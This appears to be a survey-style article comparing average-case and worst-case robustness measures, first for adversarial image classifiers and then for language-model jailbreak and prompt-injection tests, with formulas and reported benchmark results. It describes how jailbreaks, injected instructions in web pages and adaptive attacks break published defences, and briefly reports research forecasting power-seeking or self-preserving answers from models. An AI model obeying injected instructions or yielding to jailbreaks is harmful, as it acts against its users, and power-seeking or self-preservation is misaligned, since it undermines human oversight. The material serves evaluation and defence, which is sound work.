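To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the contest rules required it to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. It could abstain on the rest, and on any image an attacker sent. Attackers had full white-box access to the model. At least three people would judge each attacker's image, and it counted only if all of them were certain of the label. The first defence to last 90 days unbroken would win half the prize pool.

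Each team could submit ten attacks a day. This would have limited the judges' work, which is the main cost of this measure. A team using its full allowance for 90 days would send 900 images, which need at least 2,700 judgements. The limit wouldn't have slowed attackers who searched on a private copy.

The contest would have covered both the test set attack and changes outside the norm ball. But its result is only pass or fail, so a model with one obscure flaw scores the same as a model with thousands, and the contest couldn't measure gradual progress. A pass would also mean only that nobody had found a mistake in 90 days.

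Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. The warm-up used 1,000 images with maximum-norm changes, 1,000 with the worst rotation and shift on a grid, and 100 from an attack that uses only the model's labels. The project's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the accuracies below at 80% coverage, which means a model could abstain on a fifth of the images.

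| Entry | Clean | Rotation and shift | Maximum norm | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained for the task, October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had built a worthless defence that stopped two of the three attacks. It added random noise to each image, which kept moving the boundary that the label-only attack follows. It also rounded the model's output to 0 or 1, which left the maximum-norm attack no gradient to estimate. They expected many entries like it and intended the second phase, with live attackers, to expose them.

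That phase seems never to have happened. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the December entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* repository to September 2020. In November 2025 the project page still carried the same notice and listed no prizes and no broken or surviving defences. The strictest measure therefore has results only for attacks that were fixed in advance.

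### Weighting errors by how often attackers appear

Goodfellow's idea of weighting errors by how often attackers appear, from the paper with Gilmer and colleagues, has a simple formula. If a share π of inputs comes from attackers, r is the clean error rate and e the error rate under attack, the overall error is

$$(1-\pi)\,r+\pi\,e.$$

A defended model, with its higher r and lower e, makes fewer errors overall than an undefended one when

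$$\pi>\frac{r_{\text{def}}-r_{\text{undef}}}{(r_{\text{def}}-r_{\text{undef}})+(e_{\text{undef}}-e_{\text{def}})}.$$

This takes almost no extra computation, because developers already measure r and e. It also identifies models that are never the best choice. In the plot that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced, a model with ordinary adversarial training had better clean accuracy than the one trained by adversarial logit pairing and better robustness than the undefended one, but at every value of π, one of those two models did better overall.

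The same plot gave the 7.1% threshold for adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to produce similar scores for an image and its altered copy. The threshold is only as reliable as the measured error under attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against white-box attacks of up to ten steps, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. If the plot used those accuracies, a 7.1% threshold implies that the defence lowered clean accuracy by about 2.1 points.

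Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported that an attack of up to 1,000 steps cut the released model's accuracy to 0.6%. With no gain under attack to offset the loss of clean accuracy, the undefended model would be the better choice however common attackers were. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) found that the method may give some real robustness, though much less than its designers had claimed. If the true gain were 5 points, for example, the threshold would be about 30%.

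Few operators know π, and it probably isn't fixed, since a model that is easy to fool will attract more attackers. The calculation accounts for repetition only if e already includes it. Gilmer and colleagues note that the same plot could be made with the test set attack, but they made theirs with norm-ball changes to random images.

### Curves of success against size of change

An expectimax score applies to one value of ε. A curve shows how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, and two models' curves can cross. Szegedy and colleagues, among others, instead reduced the whole range to one distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) also averages over images. In a 2018 competition, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, attackers looked for the smallest change that would fool a classifier.

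Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, found that the curves for ImageNet models nearly all have the same shape. Let D be the size of the change, measured as the root mean square over all pixel values on the 0–255 scale, and η(D) the accuracy when the attacker can use changes up to that size. Then

$$\eta(D)\approx\eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D},\qquad D_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

The half-distortion D₁/₂, analogous to a radioactive half-life, is the size of change that halves the model's accuracy, whatever that accuracy was to begin with. The exponential fit had an average R² of 99%. The table shows five of the 16 models tested.

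| Model | Clean accuracy | Half-distortion, white-box | Half-distortion, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 77.9% | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 60.8% | 2.56 | 9.88 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary | 82.8% | 0.17 | 3.56 |
| EfficientNet, "noisy student" training | 82.7% | 0.19 | 2.37 |
| SEResNeXt-50, ordinary | 85.9% | 0.12 | 5.01 |

A half-distortion of 0.10 is tiny, the same size as changing one pixel value in a hundred by a single brightness level. On the fitted curves, the ordinary ResNet-50 is more accurate than the adversarially trained one only when D is below about 0.04.

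White-box and black-box robustness were also, if anything, negatively correlated across the models, so a benchmark that merges both kinds of attack into one score loses information. In the table, the "noisy student" network does better than SEResNeXt-50 against white-box attackers but much worse against black-box ones.

Computing the whole curve takes no longer than computing a single point on it. Maho and colleagues measured 43 seconds per ImageNet image for the curve, against 48 for the RobustBench attacks. They saved time by using only one fast attack of each kind, which makes the evaluation easier for a defence to evade.

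The images are still chosen at random. An attacker who can choose them will focus on the left end of the curve, where the images that are easiest to attack fail. At D = 0, the curve is just the clean error rate. An alternative is to report the smallest distance to an error over the whole test set. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) objects that this number depends heavily on which examples are in the set, because removing the worst one changes it. The distance is also zero for any model that gets even one clean image wrong.

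### Between the average change and the worst one

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argued that most people want something between robustness to random changes and robustness to the worst change. They proposed a family of measures with a dial q:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mu}\,L(x+d,y)^q\big)^{1/q}\Big].$$

Here μ is a distribution over the perturbation set, such as the uniform distribution on a norm ball, and L is a graded loss. Raising the loss to a high power makes large losses dominate the average. Suppose one perturbation in a thousand gives a loss of 10 and the others give 0.1. With q = 1, the result is the plain average, 0.11. The result rises to 5.0 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100, and approaches the maximum of 10 as q grows.

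Random sampling can't estimate this measure for large q because it rarely draws the high-loss changes that matter most. Rice and colleagues therefore drew a chain of samples that starts at random and increasingly favours changes with high loss, using gradients to find them. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the chain. On CIFAR-10, this method took about 500 gradient steps per image, as many as the attack they compared it with.

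| Training (CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03) | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random changes | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The network trained on random changes has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, but the adversarially trained network does from q = 100 upwards. Testing only low or only high values of q would not reveal this change in ranking.

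Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss is far below what the attack achieved. Rice and colleagues consider this a merit, since a worst-case score may overstate the danger of regions so small that random sampling would never land in them. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but a gradient attack seeks out those regions, so scores at intermediate values of q understate what an attacker can do. The value of q is also hard to interpret, because nobody can say what kind of deployment corresponds to q = 100.

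### The chance that a random change causes an error

Probabilistic robustness is easier to interpret. Webb and colleagues, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), asked how likely a random change is to cause an error:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{d\sim\mu}\big[f(x+d)\neq y\big].$$

Unlike the expectimax metric, this measure shows how common harmful changes are. If only one change in a million is harmful, plain sampling needs millions of draws per image to find any. Webb and colleagues instead used multilevel splitting, which estimates a rare probability as a product of larger ones. It keeps the random changes that bring the model closest to an error, draws new ones near them and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the changes, six rounds correspond to a probability of one in a million.

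Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned this into an accuracy. An image counts as robust if at most a share ρ of random changes cause an error:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[p(x)\le\rho\big].$$

They also trained a network to do well on this measure, by minimising the average loss over the worst few per cent of random changes. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, its clean accuracy was 93.8%. Its ProbAcc(0.01) was 88.6%, the highest of the methods they compared, but its accuracy under projected gradient descent was 0.7%. The adversarially trained network scored 82.3% on ProbAcc(0.01) and 47.1% under the same attack.

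So a network can resist 99% of the changes to almost every image while an attacker can still find a change that fools it on almost every image. This happens because images have many dimensions, as with the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, where random changes mostly cancelled out. Robey and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with two classes, the accuracy a classifier must lose for any fixed ρ above zero shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, but the loss remains at ρ = 0.

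A tolerance of 1% also gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. An image that just meets it fails after an average of 100 random changes, which take no skill to produce.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets, measuring both kinds of robustness. Its main finding is that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while methods designed for probabilistic robustness do almost nothing against strong attacks. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes to the images of up to 0.03. *PRBench* computed ProbAcc only over images that the model classifies correctly when unmodified. The next column shows ProbAcc multiplied by clean accuracy, which converts it to a share of all test images.

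| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images | Share of all images | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Random uniform noise | 94.2% | about 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | about 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |
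| Hybrid of the two aims | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 160 |

The ranking reverses when the denominator includes all images. The adversarially trained network then comes last, below even ordinary training, and random noise, which takes little compute, comes first. Zhang and colleagues have a good reason for excluding images that the model already gets wrong, since a stable wrong answer isn't robustness. But excluding those images doesn't help a user who receives a wrong answer. The phrase "for free" therefore ignores the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

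The finding holds up better for larger changes. When random changes can reach 0.12, four times as far, the ordinary network keeps its correct answer 47% of the time and the adversarially trained one does so 95% of the time. After the same multiplication, the adversarially trained network still leads, 80% to 45%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at random changes. They also credit those methods with higher clean accuracy and a smaller drop in robustness from training images to test images. Speed is a less certain advantage. Robey and colleagues presented their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench it took twice as long.

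Every such score depends on the assumed distribution μ. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore searches for the distribution, among those it permits, that gives the model the worst score. If it permitted every distribution, including one that always picks the most harmful change, the result would be robust accuracy again. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) estimate an upper bound on a network's mean squared error at a given level of noise, without needing access to its internals, and plot the results as robustness curves.

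The usual score is also a probability, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues for certified defences. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new random input has an adversarial example near it. A certified accuracy of 60% means only that the input has a 60% chance of being safe.

### The cost of the first mistake

For an attacker who can repeat a mistake, what matters is the price of finding one. If attack a costs c_a per try and succeeds with probability e_a, the expected cost of the first success, using the cheapest attack, is

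$$\min_a\ \frac{c_a}{e_a}.$$

The test set attack is one of the options, where e_a is the clean error rate r and c_a is the price of one query. It is often the cheapest option, as it was against the classifier that Chen, Carlini and Wagner defended.

The average number of tries an attacker needs can mislead. If each try has a probability r = 0.02 of succeeding, the mean is 50 tries, but half of all attackers succeed within 35 and one in ten within six. A developer who worries about the luckiest of many attackers should report the whole distribution, or the chance of success within a fixed number of tries.

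Measuring how many tries an attacker needs takes little work for a weak model and a lot for a good one. If a tester submits 10,000 random images and sees no mistakes, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average search takes more than about 3,300 tries. The number needed also falls as attacks improve. Maho and colleagues report that black-box attacks that use only the model's labels went from needing around a million queries per ImageNet image for an early attack to under a thousand by 2021. A published number of queries is therefore an upper bound, as is a published robust accuracy.

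The table compares these measures with the expectimax metric and with Goodfellow's share of errors over many submissions.

| Measure | Who picks the example? | Who picks the change? | Does repetition count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectimax error | Chance | Attacker, within the perturbation set | No |
| Unrestricted contest | Attacker | Attacker, with no limit except that the label stays clear | No, one mistake already decides the result |
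| Error weighted by attacker frequency | Chance, in the published version | Attacker, for a share π of inputs | Only if the error under attack includes it |
| Distortion curve | Chance | Attacker, at every size | No |
| Intermediate measure (q) | Chance | Chance, with extra weight on harmful changes | No |
| Probabilistic robustness | Chance | Chance | No |
| Cost of the first mistake | Attacker, if any mistake will do | Attacker, who may make none | Indirectly, since repeats cost little once a fixed model has failed |
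| Share of errors over m submissions | Attacker | Nobody, in the test set attack | Yes |

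## How do tests of language models treat the average and the worst case?

Most tests of language models report an average, as the expectimax metric does. A tester takes a fixed list of harmful requests, runs an attack on each and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Some developers and outside evaluators also report how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. A few researchers have tried to forecast how dangerous the worst of a very large number of requests will be.

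The tests cover two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, to make the model act against that user's interests.

### An average over requests

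Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, divide a jailbreak test into three steps. An attack turns a harmful request into a prompt, the model responds, and a judge scores the response s = 1 if it is harmful and s = 0 if not. With K requests and one attempt at each, the attack success rate is the expected value of

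$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i.$$

In a language model test, the request corresponds to the starting point in an image test. The tester picks the requests, the attack searches for a wording of each that works, and each request counts once in the average. If the attack tries many wordings of a request and one success is enough, the score is an average of maxima, as in expectimax.

The average means less for language models than for image classifiers. Test images come from the same distribution as the training images, but researchers compile lists of harmful requests by hand, and adding easy requests to a list raises the score even if the model stays the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, write that a held-out i.i.d. test set "no longer really exists" for language models, whose training data may cover almost the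 whole internet.

Tests of language models also have no norm ball. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble the original request, so researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text. This is more realistic, but it removes the common limit that made image defences comparable, and testers have to decide which attacks count. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker has supplied, which produces harmful output but teaches the attacker nothing new.

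An image test can reuse the original photograph's correct label, but a jailbreak test needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge. If a defence uses the tester's own judge to block harmful responses, it gets a perfect score by definition, however many harmful responses that judge misses.

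Finally, language models usually generate text partly at random. The same prompt may get a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the fiftieth time. Each prompt therefore has some probability of getting a harmful answer, which a single attempt can't reveal.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each fail on an average of 1% of 100 requests when each request is tried once. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on any request at every attempt. Model B always fails on one request and never fails on the other 99.

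| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each request | 1% | 1% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts at each request | 63% | 1% |
| 100 successes in 100 attempts at each request | almost 0% | 1% |
| One attempt at the request most likely to succeed | 1% | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. Model B is much safer by the measure in the second row, but an attacker who can choose the request and knows which one works succeeds against model B on the first attempt. An attacker who doesn't know which request works can use the test set attack, which finds it in about 50 attempts on average, and every repeat of that request then succeeds. Against model A, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, and so does each later one.

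Which model is more dangerous depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs an answer to one particular request on the list will probably get it within 100 attempts from model A, but almost certainly not from model B. Someone who wants to cause as many failures as possible would cause more by attacking model B. Repeated failures may matter less when the harm comes from information, since an attacker needs to obtain working instructions only once.

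The third row uses a rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026) that measures how reliable an attack is by counting a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. Together, the two rules show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few requests, but neither is enough on its own to tell which model is better.

### Success within k attempts

Let θᵢ be the chance that a single attempt at request i succeeds. If attempts are independent, the success rate within k attempts, often written ASR@k, is

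$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[1-(1-\theta_i)^k\Big].$$

For a given average a of the θᵢ, this is highest when the risk is the same for every request and lowest when some requests always succeed and the rest never do. Therefore

$$a\;\le\;\text{ASR@}k\;\le\;1-(1-a)^k.$$

A single-attempt score of 1% can become anything from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts, and Models A and B are at the two ends of this range. Testers therefore have to measure how the score changes with the number of attempts.

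The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's model in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. They succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every target had the same 4.7% risk on each attempt, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The result at ten attempts was close to that, but at 100 the attacks still failed in more than a third of cases, so some targets must be far harder to attack than the 4.7% average suggests.

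Feng and colleagues model this unevenness with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They prove that for a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that survive shrinks as a power of N:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here α and β set the shape of the distribution, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When the exponent α is small, the risk grows slowly with more attempts, because many requests have only a tiny chance of being broken on any given attempt. Suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts. After 1,000, it will have broken about 84% if α is 0.4, but only about 68% if α is 0.1.

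Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their prediction was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on single attempts but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt would have misidentified the greater threat.

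The formula's estimated α applies to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and may not hold for another. The formula also treats attempts as independent, but a person who learns from each refusal should do better than it predicts. And it implies that every request eventually succeeds, because the right-hand side goes to zero as N grows. But 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

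The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 63% of requests within 100 attempts. Checking the successes by hand therefore becomes more important as a test allows more attempts.

### Results from 2026

Developers publish many of these figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July results for a prompt-injection benchmark that allows up to 15 attempts.

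| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

For both Opus models, the attack success rate rises about tenfold between one attempt and 15. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, 15 attempts against Opus 5 would succeed about 0.03 times per target. Since attacks succeeded on 2.0% of targets, they succeeded only once or twice on each of those, on average. Opus 5's weaknesses on this benchmark look more like model A's than model B's, although 15 attempts are too few to reveal much about the targets on which none succeeded.

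Results also depend heavily on the environment in which the model works. VentureBeat reports figures from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If all targets had been equally vulnerable, eight attempts would have pushed the success rate past 78%. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. An average over both settings would be a poor guide to either, and an attacker who can choose will avoid the coding environment.

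Some tests allow many attempts but report a single-attempt score. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, then calculated the share of all attacks that succeeded. With the newest safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.4%. Each of Anthropic's scores is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means 30 to 45 successes. If the attacker used every attempt, the same score could mean that it succeeded once or twice in every environment or that all its successes came from a single environment.

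A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an attacker might create, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.3% of such scenarios are vulnerable. Attackers don't create scenarios at random, so even that limit is optimistic.

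Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For chemical and biological misuse, it reports the chance of a break in one attempt. In reports from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological one. By the inequality above, a model that scores 1.4% could have anywhere from a 1.4% to a 76% chance of a break within 100 independent attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker did find that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

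For prompt injection, the tracker allows 15 attacks. iAfrica reports that two Google models did best, Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. The gap is so large that almost any reasonable way of counting attempts would still rank both Google models ahead of Nemotron.

The single-attempt average is still the right figure for estimating the number of victims. If agents meet a million injected pages and 0.2% of the attacks work, about 2,000 succeed, whether the risk is spread evenly across the pages or concentrated in a few. The average no longer gives the right estimate once attackers learn which pages work and copy them.

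### One method for every request

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer every harmful request on a list. Testers who use this criterion check whether anyone can find such a method and ignore methods that work on only part of the list.

A universal jailbreak must work on every request in the test, so the attacker has less freedom than under the usual score, as when one change must work for every image. If three methods each unlock a different third of the requests, an attacker who can match the method to the request succeeds every time, but none of the three is a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is also harder to find when the list of requests is longer, so a developer can make a model look safer by testing more requests.

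A test for universal jailbreaks comes closer to measuring the damage after one attacker's discovery than the usual score, which treats every request as a new problem. A method that works on every listed request will probably work on others too, and once someone publishes it, people with no skill can use it. The ring attack on KataGo spread this way.

Blocking a known method is limited evidence of worst-case robustness, because an attacker can pick another method. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Blocking it mattered because the technique had prompted US export controls, but the figure is an average for that technique alone.

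### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A developer can test thousands of queries before release, but users may send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at that scale from small tests in which no failure appears. They assign each query x an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then define three risks for n queries drawn from the same distribution as the test:

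- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n elicitation probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, or $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p(x_i))$.

With 100 requests drawn at random, aggregate risk averages 63% for both model A and model B, so it can't distinguish them. Worst-query risk can, because it stays at 1% for model A but reaches 100% for model B if the draw includes the bad request. Of the measures in use for language models, worst-query risk comes nearest to the true worst case, because it lets the attacker keep the best of n random queries. As n grows, it approaches the highest risk of any query in the distribution.

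The forecast relies on a regularity in the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) often falls as a power of n:

$$-\log Q(n)\;\approx\;C\,n^{-\gamma},$$

where C and γ are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate these from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the line. In an invented case, the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The formula then predicts about 0.2% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. None of the queries in the small test would have been likely to produce a failure, yet their probabilities give a warning.

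The team tested the method with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four models and up to 100,000 generated queries per substance. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. An alternative method, which fits a curve to all the queries, had an average error of a factor of 250. The team's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

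A smaller experiment came closer to a real jailbreak test. The team sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and checked each response for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the time the method correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more often than not.

The method also works without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and asked which would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The team acknowledges that answers to such questions may not predict what a model would do in open-ended work.

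These forecasts rely on the assumption that queries in use will resemble those in the test, which fails when an attacker studies the model and changes approach. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but a real one can be millions of times larger. A forecast based on random queries could also miss failures that only a directed search finds, as random testing did with the networks trained on concentric spheres.

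### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say most evaluations of language model defences lack a directed search. Many papers reuse a fixed set of prompts that worked on older models. Others run a general attack algorithm with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier.

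"The Attacker Moves Second" re-tests 12 published defences, using against each the type of attack thought most likely to work. Three types were automated, and the fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences against prompt injection, show the size of the difference. Both try to keep the model's attention on the user's task. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% on the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both defences. Contest participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The researchers checked every success by hand to make sure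 none merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

The same thing happened with image defences, where stronger attacks overturned one published score after another. But while a simple gradient algorithm beats human attackers on images, people still often succeed on text where algorithms fail. A tester therefore can't reliably estimate the maximum for text by running a standard program, and an equivalent of AutoAttack would be much less informative than it is for images.

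Nasr and colleagues give attackers a large budget because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much work that takes. Their scores are therefore poor estimates of what an ordinary attacker would achieve in 15 attempts. They also warn against comparing the defences with one another, because they tested each one on its original benchmark. Their score is still an average over a benchmark's scenarios. Better attacks improve the maximum found within each scenario, but the tester still chooses the scenarios.

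Jones and colleagues object to relying on optimisation alone, because it may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. This objection is fair for accidents and unskilled misuse, but weaker for determined attackers, who will run their own searches and can share what they find.

Some recent system cards use adaptive attackers. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with safeguards. These figures are more trustworthy than a near-zero score on old prompts, though they come from only one attack tool.

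### Has the problem become harder?

Rando and colleagues think research on attacks has moved from a simple problem it never solved to several harder ones. They argue that the goals are vaguer, the attacks are harder to search for, and the results are harder to evaluate. Many leading models are also available only as online services that change without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test on the same model. They warn that another decade of work could end without meaningful progress.

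They also set out three opposing views. Some researchers reply that the problems are messy because they are now realistic, whereas the norm ball was a toy problem. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for this change in 2018. This is a convincing reason to study jailbreaks, but it doesn't make an attack success rate easier to interpret.

Others argue that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial images, because an image classifier has to give every label in the right circumstances, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour in all circumstances. A model could do that by refusing everything, so the argument holds only if the tester also measures usefulness. The unrestricted image contest set a minimum accuracy on clean images, but a general-purpose language model has no single set of tasks on which to set such a minimum.

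A third group thinks a system may be secure enough if several safeguards together make failure unlikely. That depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, so a low success rate per attempt can support this argument only with evidence that the operator limits attempts, including those spread over many accounts.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they are studying a real security risk or a scientific question. For a real risk, showing that a harmful attack works can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For a scientific question, they prefer small, formally defined problems like the norm ball. Such problems would make scores comparable again.
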